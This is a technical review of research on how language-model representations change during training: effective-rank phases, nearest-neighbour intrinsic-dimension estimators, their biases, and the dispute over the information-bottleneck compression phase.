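Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether the rising learning rate causes the first phase, although neither was designed to test this. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, trained small transformers with 405,000 to 85 million parameters on eight algorithmic tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition. The learning rate rose for the first 1,000 steps, but the effective rank reached its lowest point within about 200 steps and then began to recover. If the rising learning rate were the only cause, the fall should have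 lasted longer.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, retrained a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast time series. They trained one version from its pretrained weights and another from random weights, both with learning-rate warm-up. Starting from random weights, the effective rank averaged over all 28 layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. Starting from pretrained weights, it declined gradually from about 50 to about 27, so warm-up alone does not produce such a rapid collapse. An untrained network spreads its activations randomly over hundreds of directions, and much of the early fall may be the loss of that random spread. Training from random weights without warm-up would test this directly.

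How far the effective rank falls also depends on the probe set. On modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, Billa found a minimum of about 2 at all five model sizes. That fits a known solution in which the network places the numbers on a circle, which takes up two directions. On sorting, the minimum rose with model size.

### Do other measurements show the same phases?

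Billa also measured effective rank in Pythia, using seven small sets of prompts on topics such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. In the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models, the effective rank fell by 50–75% from the start of training to steps 64–128 and then partly recovered. All seven sets reached their minimum at around steps 32–256. In Pythia-2.8B, the effective rank fell on every set throughout the 17 checkpoints Billa measured between steps 50,000 and 80,000.

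Billa's study is a useful partial replication. It confirms the early collapse in two models and a late decline in a third, but doesn't cover the larger model's expansion. Billa computes effective rank from singular values, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared with those Li and colleagues report. Most of the prompt sets are small, with as few as 16 prompts, which makes the estimates noisy.

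The trend can depend on which spectrum is measured, even in the same models. In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) computed the spectrum of the tokens within each sentence and averaged its entropy over 1,000 sentences. In Pythia-1B, this entropy dipped briefly at steps 8–64 and fell further after about step 1,000, without the long expansion that Li and colleagues found.

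The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues measure how the final tokens of different texts vary, while Liu and colleagues measure how tokens vary within one sentence. Tokens within a sentence could become more alike while different texts spread out. Liu and colleagues also don't centre the token states, so the growth of massive activations at the first token could explain some of the later decline.

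*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports three phases in which effective rank expands, stabilises and concentrates. The paper is not a replication, because these phases occur across the layers of finished Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, not over training.

### What the model can do in each phase

Li and colleagues connect the expansion with memorising short phrases and the contraction with using longer context. To measure memorisation, they compare the language model with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed it there. They compute the rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models assign to the answers to trivia questions in the TriviaQA dataset.

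About 89% of the matching endings have five tokens or fewer, so a high correlation means that the language model's probabilities follow the statistics of short phrases. In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, this correlation rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed low for much of training and then jumped at about the time the memorisation measure levelled off, so most of the improvement came during the contraction.

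The timing is interesting, but the measurements don't fully support the interpretation. TriviaQA tests the recall of facts, so accuracy could jump without any better use of long context. The scoring may also exaggerate the jump, since an answer that needs several correct tokens can keep scoring zero while the probability of each token steadily rises. Billa used log-probabilities alongside accuracy for this reason, citing earlier work that traced some sudden gains to the choice of metric.

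Across six models, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranges from about −0.62 to −0.89. These values overstate the evidence that a lower effective rank is better. Accuracy also improved during the expansion, when effective rank was rising, so the negative correlation must come mostly from other parts of training. Successive checkpoints of one run are also not independent, and almost any two quantities that change steadily with training will correlate strongly.

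Billa tested whether the effective rank on a task's own inputs changes before the model learns the task. In the small algorithmic models, it did so for the harder tasks in 75–100% of cases, depending on model size. In Pythia-160M it changed after the behaviour, and in Pythia-410M the results were mixed. In Pythia-2.8B, the effective rank continued to decline through step 65,000, around which the model's arithmetic is known to change abruptly, and it showed no special change on the arithmetic prompts. Billa attributes the difference between the small models and Pythia to the prompts, which match the training data in the small models but not in Pythia. The phases in a general language model cannot yet be used to predict that a particular skill is about to appear.

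*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* compares 108 small models that differ in size, token budget, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. The effective rank of their final-token representations varied little and did not account for the differences in performance. This is evidence against using effective rank as a general measure of model quality. However, the models have at most 75 million parameters outside the embeddings and were compared only at the end of training, so the result doesn't rule out a meaningful change in effective rank within one run.

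### A toy model of the expansion and contraction

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues built a model small enough to analyse. Each input belongs to a class, which stands for the next token. A linear map turns the input into a short vector of features, and a second linear map $W$ turns the features into one score per class. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class.

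The toy model shares two properties with language models. Some classes are much more common than others, just as some words are. The toy model also has fewer features than classes, like a language model with a few thousand features and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Li and colleagues call this second property an information bottleneck.

Training depends on the prediction errors. Let $A$ be a matrix with one row per example and one column per class, containing the predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If $f$ is the matrix of features and $\eta$ the learning rate, gradient descent changes the two parts of the model at the rates

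$$\dot f = -\eta A W^{\top}, \qquad \dot W = -\eta f^{\top} A.$$

The features change in proportion to the weights, and the weights in proportion to the features. Li and colleagues prove that if $f^{\top}f = WW^{\top}$ at the start, this equality persists throughout training. The features and the weights then have the same singular values and line up along the same directions in feature space. Each shared singular value $\sigma_i$ changes at the rate

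$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i,$$

where $g_i$ says how strongly the current errors push along direction $i$. A direction that is already large therefore tends to grow faster. At the start of training, the size of the most common class limits how large $g_i$ can be, which is part of the reason the model learns common classes first.

In the simulation, the common classes first move apart, and the features and weights align. The model then becomes more confident about the common classes, its features spread out, and the effective rank rises. The rare classes separate last. No unused directions are left, so the model reuses existing ones. After about 200 steps, the larger singular value grows faster than the smaller one, and the effective rank falls.

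This fall in effective rank is a result of the simulation. The equation helps to explain it but does not predict it alone. Suppose the two singular values are 2 and 1, so the directions hold 80% and 20% of the variance and the effective rank is 1.65. If both singular values double, the shares and the effective rank stay the same. If they instead become 4 and 1.5, the effective rank drops to 1.45. So the effective rank falls only if $g_i$ is larger for the dominant direction, and growth in proportion to size doesn't guarantee that.

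Li and colleagues also removed the conditions one at a time. With equally common classes, the effective rank kept rising and never contracted. The same happened with three features for four classes. Three features are enough because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. When they replaced cross-entropy with mean squared error, the effective rank rose and quickly leveled off. With unequal classes, the model trained on squared error learned only the most common ones.

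These controls show which conditions the contraction needs in the toy model, but they cannot show that language models contract for the same reason, because ordinary pretraining combines unequal frequencies, a bottleneck and cross-entropy loss. The toy model is also linear, and it assumes that inputs are so distinct that learning from one has no direct effect on the features of another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for language.

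A better test would be to train small language models either with a vocabulary smaller than the number of features or on artificial text in which all tokens are equally common. If the contraction disappeared only in those runs, the explanation would be much stronger. The time-series experiment removes the bottleneck, with 1,024 output values for 1,024 features, but it can't serve as this test because it also uses a different loss and different data.

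### Does the contraction consolidate anything?

Li and colleagues call the third phase "anisotropic consolidation", a name that suggests the model gathers useful information into the directions with the most variance. They tested how much those directions matter in fully trained models by deleting either the top directions or all the others, then measuring accuracy on SciQ. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

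| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |

On SciQ questions, Pythia-1B does no better than guessing with only its top ten directions, and slightly better than normal without them. This ablation shows that the model's answers don't depend on the directions with the most variance. Li and colleagues conclude that the model needs the whole spectrum, which is too strong, because it evidently doesn't need even the top 50 directions for this test.

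This fits poorly with the word "consolidation", because if the contraction had moved the information needed for SciQ into the dominant directions, removing them should hurt performance. Variance may become concentrated in those directions without the useful information moving there too. Some of the dominant directions could come from massive activations.

However, the ablation compares very unequal numbers of directions, since removing ten from Pythia-1B leaves 2,038, while keeping ten leaves only ten. Ten directions from the middle of the spectrum might do just as badly alone. The ablation also covers only finished models. To find out what the contraction did, one would repeat the test at checkpoints before and after the effective rank peaks, comparing the top ten directions with ten random ones each time.

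*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) offers a possible reason why directions with little variance matter. After "She poured the milk into the", a model may give "cup" and "glass" almost equal scores. Raising both scores by the same amount does not affect the choice between them, but a tiny change in their difference can reverse it. A direction that barely changes the scores overall can therefore decide the prediction.

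Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families on 1,024 documents. In each model, Xu took the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least, replaced the final state's component along them with its average, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. Replacing the component moved the scores less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

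Xu ranks directions by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them, whereas Li and colleagues rank them by how much the representations vary along them. These rankings may differ, but Xu also tested the directions of greatest variance and found that, relative to how much they moved the scores, they changed the prediction far less than the least amplified directions did. Both studies suggest that a direction's size is a poor guide to its importance, and effective rank measures only relative size.

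An earlier version of Xu's paper, *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), is more closely related to the phases. It measured whether the distances between representations match the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. They matched better than chance in seven Pythia models and three others. In the late layers of Pythia models with up to 1,024 features, the match gradually disappeared during training even though the loss kept improving, while models with 2,048 or more features kept it.

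Xu traced the loss of this match to a few dominant directions that moved away from those the unembedding uses. Removing them restored the match, so the structure useful for prediction was still there. This would explain how a model can look more concentrated by effective rank without being better organised for prediction. Xu found that neither spectral measures nor the loss curve revealed the difference. The finding deserves some caution because Xu's November revision has a new title and a different central argument.

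It is also unclear whether anything shrinks during the third phase. Li and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract says the model keeps variance in the dominant directions while contracting the others, but another abstract of the same paper, on Google's research site, describes expansion only along the dominant directions. In the toy model, effective rank falls because the larger singular value grows faster. Only the total variance could distinguish contraction from expansion. Until someone reports it alongside the phases, it is safest to use "contraction" to mean a fall in effective rank and to treat "consolidation" as a hypothesis about what that fall means.

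### Changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to make it a useful assistant. Li and colleagues followed this post-training in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. The post-training has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses. Direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems such as mathematics questions and rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

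The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise during preference optimisation comes from the form of the loss, which resembles the contrastive losses of image models. Those losses push good and bad examples apart and are known to raise the effective rank. The analogy is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the loss.

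They suggest that during supervised fine-tuning, the model uses the extra directions to memorise its training examples, which makes it less robust. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from different points in pretraining on a set of conversations from Anthropic. With more pretraining, the fine-tuned models' loss fell on held-out conversations from the same set, but levelled off or rose slightly on a different set, AlpacaFarm.

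They also fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm, and had a language model judge the two copies' answers to the same instructions. As pretraining got longer, the win rate of the copy trained on Anthropic's conversations fell from 14% to 9%. Later checkpoints therefore seem more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. They had a higher effective rank but had also seen more data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of geometry from that of longer pretraining.

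Li and colleagues call the rising stages "entropy-seeking", referring to the entropy of the covariance spectrum rather than the model's uncertainty about the next token. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that too much supervised fine-tuning narrows the distribution over next tokens. After more fine-tuning, reinforcement learning peaked at step 50 instead of step 250. Another model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, did not show this collapse under the same procedure.

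The effective rank and the output entropy can move in opposite directions, because the effective rank depends on how the model's representations differ between texts and the output entropy on how uncertain its prediction is for each text. For example, a model that gives probability 1 to a different next token for every text has zero output entropy, but its representations may occupy many directions. A higher effective rank is therefore not evidence that a model's answers have become more varied.

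For reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues measured the variety of solutions with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. They generated 512 answers to each problem in AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics questions. After 2,400 training steps, the model had a higher pass@16 than the model it started from, but a lower pass@256 than the starting model and checkpoints from partway through training.

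Such a reversal can happen if training makes the model reliable on some problems and unable to solve others. Suppose one model can solve 60% of the problems, each with a 50% chance per attempt, and another can solve 90%, each with a 2% chance per attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model solves about 60% of the problems and the second about 25%. With 256 attempts, the first still solves about 60%, while the second solves 89%.

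Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps the model explore, and that reinforcement learning gives up some of this exploration for reliability. Effective rank and pass@256 do fall together in Tülu 3.1, but rewarding correct answers could lower both without either causing the other. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, and the post-training curve comes from one model. A test of their suggestion could add a penalty during reinforcement learning that keeps the effective rank from falling. If pass@256 still dropped by the same amount, the fall in effective rank would not explain the loss of exploration.

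*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) applies the same effective-rank formula to the difference between a model's weights before and after post-training. In its tests on Qwen3-8B, the weight changes of one variant trained with reinforcement learning had the highest effective rank in every layer. This is compatible with the fall in Tülu 3.1, because a change to the weights can involve many directions and still concentrate the variance of the representations in a few.

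## Estimating intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

A flat ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an effective rank of 2, and the gap can be much wider for other curves. Suppose a layer has 100 features and its inputs differ only in an angle $\theta$, spaced evenly around the circle. The features are $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$, $\sin 2\theta$ and so on, up to $\cos 50\theta$ and $\sin 50\theta$. All 100 have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the effective rank is 100. But the points lie on a closed curve and the angle alone locates each one, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a similar curve in recordings from mice, where the activity of head-direction cells lies on a ring that encodes the direction the animal is facing but twists through many dimensions.

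The covariance spectrum cannot distinguish this curve from a round cloud that fills all 100 dimensions. The distances between neighbouring points can.

### From distances to a dimension

If points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the number within distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$. Doubling $r$ therefore doubles the count in one dimension and multiplies it by about 1,000 in ten. As a result, a point's second-nearest neighbour in high dimensions is usually only slightly farther away than its nearest.

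TwoNN, the two-nearest-neighbour estimator that Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the ratio of those two distances, $r_2/r_1$. Given $r_2$, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that the ratio exceeds some value $\mu$ is the share of the ball's volume within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre, which is $\mu^{-d}$. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio averages $1/d$ over many points, so with $N$ points the estimate is

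$$\hat d = \Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\frac{r_2(x_i)}{r_1(x_i)}\Big]^{-1}.$$

One point is far too few for a real estimate, but it shows how the formula behaves:

| Change | Distances | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Both distances doubled | 2 and 2.2 | 10.5 |
| 1 added to both distances | 2 and 2.1 | 20.5 |
| 3 added to both squared distances | 2 and 2.05 | 39.1 |

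Enlarging the whole cloud doesn't change the estimate. Adding the same amount to every distance raises it, because the ratio moves closer to 1. The last row is the most realistic, since independent variation in many new directions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, uses the first $k$ neighbours of each point:

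$$\hat d_k(x) = \Big[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\Big]^{-1}.$$

With $k=2$ this is the TwoNN estimate for a single point. To combine the estimates from all points, one should average the inverses $1/\hat d_k(x)$ and invert the result. Averaging the estimates themselves gives a value about 6% too high for $k=20$, and for $k=2$ the expected value is infinite.

Gride, the generalised ratios estimator of Denti and colleagues (2022), compares the $k$-th neighbour with the $2k$-th. If $\mu$ is the ratio of their distances, the ball that reaches the nearer one takes up a share $u = \mu^{-d}$ of the larger ball's volume. The probability density of this share is

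$$p(u) = \frac{u^{k-1}(1-u)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)},$$

where the beta function $B$ makes the total probability 1. A computer searches for the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. The ball that reaches the $2k$-th neighbour has about twice the volume of the ball that reaches the $k$-th, so a typical ratio is $2^{1/d}$, or 1.07 in ten dimensions. Setting $k=1$ gives TwoNN again.

A larger $k$ measures the cloud at a larger scale, which can change the estimated dimension. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) explain that noise can hide the cloud's shape at small distances, while curvature can distort the estimate at large ones. They vary $k$ and pick a value by eye on a plateau where the estimate hardly changes.

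All three estimators assume that the density is uniform out to the farthest neighbour they use. This assumption fails in high dimensions. Among 10,000 points in a two-dimensional disc, the point nearest the centre is about 1% of the way to the edge. In a 20-dimensional ball it is 63% of the way, and in 100 dimensions 91%. A neighbourhood then covers much of the cloud, including its edge, and the estimate comes out too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that the underestimate grew drastically with dimension. The error bars in this literature don't reflect this bias, and they are small because TwoNN's random error is only about 1% with 10,000 points.

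### Image classifiers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) popularised the method in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They applied TwoNN to 14 trained image classifiers and found that the estimate rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, a profile they called a hunchback. In two of the three families of networks, the estimate peaked at 100 to 120. They treated values above about 20 as lower bounds, so the true peak may have been much higher.

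In the last hidden layer of one classifier, VGG-16, TwoNN estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18, but covering 90% of the variance took about 200 principal directions. To test whether this gap came from curvature, Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the representations. The estimate for the Gaussian points was far higher and kept growing as they added points, while the estimate for the real representations was low and stable. This is good evidence that the representations have structure that their covariance spectrum does not capture.

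Across the 14 networks, those with lower estimates in the last hidden layer tended to have lower test error (correlation 0.94). This relationship has not held up well in language models. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found that it varied widely in strength between datasets and disappeared when they compared all the models that beat the baseline accuracy.

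Ansuini and colleagues also followed one VGG-16 network as it learned to classify small photographs. During training, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose substantially in the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones. In the last hidden layer, it fell at first and then slowly rose, without much overfitting. They called this analysis exploratory and expected the trend to depend on the architecture and the data.

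Their explanation for the hunchback came from an experiment on handwritten digits. They brightened each image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels, and the images' estimated dimension fell from about 13 to about 3. The true dimension cannot have fallen, because the change added a way for the images to differ and removed none. The estimate fell because brightness now varied so much that it dominated the distances between images. A small network trained on the original digits had no hunchback, but the same network trained on the brightened digits did. This suggests that early layers raise the estimate by removing dominant but irrelevant variation.

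### Language model checkpoints

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) ran TwoNN on Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the final token's representations from 10,000 sentences of 17 words each, generated from an artificial grammar. In all three models, the estimate dropped sharply before about step 1,000, and then the values shifted between layers. Scores on language tasks began to improve at about the same step. Ordinary text from the Pile, Pythia's training data, produced a similar transition.

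Cheng and colleagues used Gride on Pythia-6.9B and found that the estimate instead increased at every layer until the end of training, while a peak in the middle layers became more pronounced. The choice of text is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both studies used short passages from the Pile. Both results could hold if the growth came after the early drop. But the studies also measured at different scales, and a direct comparison would require running both estimators on the same checkpoints.

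Joshi and colleagues gave Pythia models short arithmetic questions and saw a hunchback shape develop in the intrinsic dimension estimates during training. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise just after the estimate reached a low point. Their suggestion that such curves can show whether a model is generalising or memorising goes beyond the evidence, because the timing alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

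*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) uses "intrinsic dimension" to mean the number of parameters needed to fine-tune a model for a task, not a property of the shape of its representations. It found that this number fell steadily while RoBERTa was pretraining.

### The objection from Lipschitz layers

Schulte and Rügamer argue that none of these estimates track the true intrinsic dimension. They define it as the pointwise dimension, which is the power at which the probability inside a small ball shrinks as its radius $r$ goes to zero:

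$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln P(\text{ball of radius } r \text{ around } x)}{\ln r}.$$

A function is Lipschitz if it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor $L$. Such a function sends a ball of radius $r$ into a ball of radius $Lr$, so the new ball holds at least as much probability as the old one. As $r$ goes to zero, the constant $L$ stops mattering, so the function can't increase the dimension. Linear layers, convolutions, the usual activation functions and normalisation are all Lipschitz, and self-attention is Lipschitz for bounded inputs, so the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next. Estimates nevertheless increase in early layers, even when Schulte and Rügamer measure each image class separately.

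For image classifiers, this is a serious problem for the usual reading of the hunchback. It is less serious for language models, where researchers usually measure only the final token. That token's state depends on the states of all the tokens in the layer below, so its dimension can rise as attention brings in information from the rest of the text. The theorem only limits this dimension to that of all the tokens' states taken together.

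The theorem also compares layers within one network, whereas a training curve compares one layer at different checkpoints. The layer's function changes between checkpoints, so its true dimension may rise, up to the dimension of the network's input. This would happen, for example, if the layer first mapped every input onto a line and later kept two coordinates separate. The rise that Ansuini and colleagues saw in the middle layers is still hard to explain, because they attribute the flat profile of an untrained network to random weights preserving the input's dimension. If so, the middle layers start at the limit, and training cannot raise their true dimension.

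Schulte and Rügamer have another result for language models that does apply to every checkpoint. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so the possible prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each layer produces one representation per position in a prompt, so the possible representations can be numbered too. Each representation that can occur has a positive probability, and the probability of a ball around it never falls below that value, however small the ball becomes. The limit above is therefore zero. This makes the true dimension zero at every layer throughout training, so no curve from a language model can show it changing.

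They don't extend this result to images, although digital images are also finite in number. They argue that light varies continuously and pixels only approximate it, whereas there is no natural way to blend one word smoothly into another. This distinction is fair, but it means that "true dimension" describes an idealised set of images, not the stored files. The result for text therefore holds only if we don't idealise text in a similar way.

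### What the estimates follow instead

In three language models, Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances to neighbours from the first up to the 64th grew by similar amounts through the early layers. The ratios between these distances therefore moved towards 1 and the estimates rose, as in the example where adding 1 to both distances raises the estimate from 10.5 to 20.5. They attribute the growing distances to longer representation vectors. Longer vectors can't fully explain the rising estimates, because multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged.

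They also found that the estimates rise and fall across layers much like the entropy of the covariance spectrum, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. They conclude that the estimates reflect how variance is distributed over linear directions. Nearest-neighbour estimates and linear measures also partly match during training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that in Pythia-1.4B the participation ratio within documents drops sharply, recovers and falls back late in training. The early drop resembles the one Lee and colleagues found in the same model with TwoNN.

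The covariance spectrum does not determine the TwoNN estimate. Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real representations, and the estimate for these points was much higher. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence, the TwoNN estimate in trained models fell sharply, while the number of principal directions needed to explain 99% of the variance rose.

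### Dimension at a finite scale

Lee and colleagues answer the objection that text is discrete by asking what the dimension would be if the points had come from a continuous surface. A more general reply is that an estimate describes the point cloud at the distances between the sampled points, not in the limit of zero distance.

On the curve with 100 features, two points 0.001 and 0.002 radians from a given point are at distances of 0.21 and 0.41, so doubling the angle doubles the distance, as on a straight line. Points 0.1 and 0.2 radians away are at distances of 10.9 and 10.4, because the curve has already bent back on itself. If these were the two nearest neighbours, TwoNN would estimate a dimension of about 18. The curve therefore looks one-dimensional in a dense sample but high-dimensional in a sparse one.

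This reading also removes the conflict with the theorem. For example, 1,000 points on a strip one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide give an estimate close to 1, because neighbouring points are much farther apart than the strip is wide. A layer that stretches the width by a factor of 100,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2. The layer is Lipschitz, and the true dimension is 2 both before and after the stretch. The stretching factor drops out of the proof only because the radius of the balls shrinks to zero, which can't happen with a finite sample.

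The drawback of this reading is that the estimate depends on the sample. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 texts for each and Gride with the 64th and 128th neighbours. Nouns had the higher estimate in nearly every layer, but prepositions had the higher estimate when each group contained 25 different words with 400 texts per word.

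The reason is that representations of the same final word cluster together. If each word has more than 128 texts, both neighbours can come from the same word, and the estimate measures how context changes that word's representation, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. If each word has 64 texts or fewer, both neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate measures how the words are arranged, which is the global regime. The original comparison was therefore between a local estimate for the roughly 43 prepositions, which averaged about 230 texts each, and a global estimate for the 2,600 nouns, which averaged about four.

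The switch begins when the number of texts per word equals the rank of the farther neighbour. Osman and colleagues confirmed this in eight models, including four sizes of Pythia. Adding distinct words lowers the estimate in the local regime and raises it in the global regime. Near the switch, a sharp extra peak can appear in the late layers, but Osman and colleagues regard it as an artefact. The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so it is more likely to be a real property of the models.

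This may affect the shuffling result. In the grammar that Lee and colleagues used, an ordinary sentence ends in one of 50 job names, so each name ends about 200 of the 10,000 sentences. After shuffling, any word can come last, and most words end only about a dozen sentences each. Unless every input ends with a full stop, part of the collapse could come from the greater variety of final words rather than the loss of meaning.

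A fixed probe set keeps the number of texts per word constant during training, but the clusters can still change. Osman and colleagues measured clustering as the fraction of a point's neighbours that share its final word. In finished models, this fraction was close to 1 in the early and middle layers, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the last layers for the most varied sets of words. If the fraction also changes between checkpoints, the estimate can move from one regime to the other and produce what looks like a phase.

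### What to report from a curve

Suppose the Gride estimate for a middle layer rises from 12 to 20 between two checkpoints. This means that, on these texts and at this scale, the number of neighbours now grows with distance as it would in a 20-dimensional cloud of points instead of a 12-dimensional one. The rise does not show that the model now uses eight more variables. Joshi and colleagues typically found values between 5 and 37, including on arithmetic questions that vary in little more than two numbers. Lee and colleagues compared a grammar with 12 independent word choices to one with 3, and the estimates differed by about 25, although the number of choices differed by only 9.

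The report should give the number of inputs, the ranks of the neighbours and the number of texts per final word. It should also include:

1. The curve at several scales, and again on half the inputs. If the rise appears at only one scale, the scale is part of the finding.
2. The fraction of neighbours that share a final word, at every checkpoint.
3. The same estimate for Gaussian points with each checkpoint's covariance. If the Gaussian curve rises in the same way, a change in the spectrum may be enough to explain the result. If it stays flat, the change is in curvature or clustering, which effective rank cannot detect.

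## Estimating mutual information: the dispute over a compression phase

Unlike variances and distances, mutual information does not depend on the coordinates a layer uses, and a bit means the same thing in every layer and network. It therefore seemed ideal to track during training, and in 2017 it led to a widely cited claim that networks learn by compressing their inputs. Much of the debate since then has been about whether the published curves show mutual information at all.

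### The information bottleneck and the 2017 experiment

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that a good layer keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest of the input. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis written under Tishby, sets out the idea. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label and $T$ the layer's representation, the best layer minimises

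$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information and $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so it can't know more about the input than that layer does. This rule is called the data processing inequality.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the proposal on a very small task. The input had 12 binary values, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, and a rule with a little randomness determined the yes-or-no label. The network was fully connected, with layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. Its hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out, or saturates, at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and used all 4,096 patterns. They repeated the experiment with 50 random initialisations.

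The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). Their estimated information about the input then fell over thousands of epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting and compression phases.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to noise. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a random batch of examples, so updates vary between batches. After about 350 epochs, this variation became much larger than the average update, and the weights began to move almost at random among settings with low error. They argued that this random walk removes any information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label. In the thesis, Shwartz-Ziv supports this with runs at different batch sizes, in which compression began later when the noise took longer to exceed the average update.

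They also believed that compression largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning, but their own results were less favourable to this idea. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and the network's predictions became worse.

### A different activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with rectified linear units (ReLU), which most practical networks of the time used. The networks still generalised well, but the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

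They used a different estimator on a larger network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found the same contrast. If compression explained why deep learning works, it should not have disappeared with such an ordinary change.

### Why the bin width decides the result

The estimate can depend on the activation function because the true mutual information hardly changes during training. In an ordinary network the input determines the activations exactly, so knowing the input removes all uncertainty about them, and the estimate is simply the entropy of the binned activations. For a layer of $d$ units with a smooth distribution and small bins of width $\Delta$,

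$$H(\text{binned } T) \approx h(T) - d\log_2 \Delta.$$

Here $h(T)$ is the differential entropy, which measures how widely the activations spread. Halving the bin width adds about one bit per unit. As the bin width approaches zero, the estimate grows without limit, so the true mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs. A single activation with unlimited precision can encode unlimited detail about the input.

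For the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 task, the estimated mutual information stops growing at 12 bits as the bins shrink, which is the true value throughout training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* shows for the 2017 network that the curves stay close to 12 bits with small bins but rise and fall with larger ones.

Adding noise leads to the same difficulty. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise that the researcher adds to the activations for the measurement, then

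$$I(X;T+\varepsilon) = h(T+\varepsilon) - h(\varepsilon).$$

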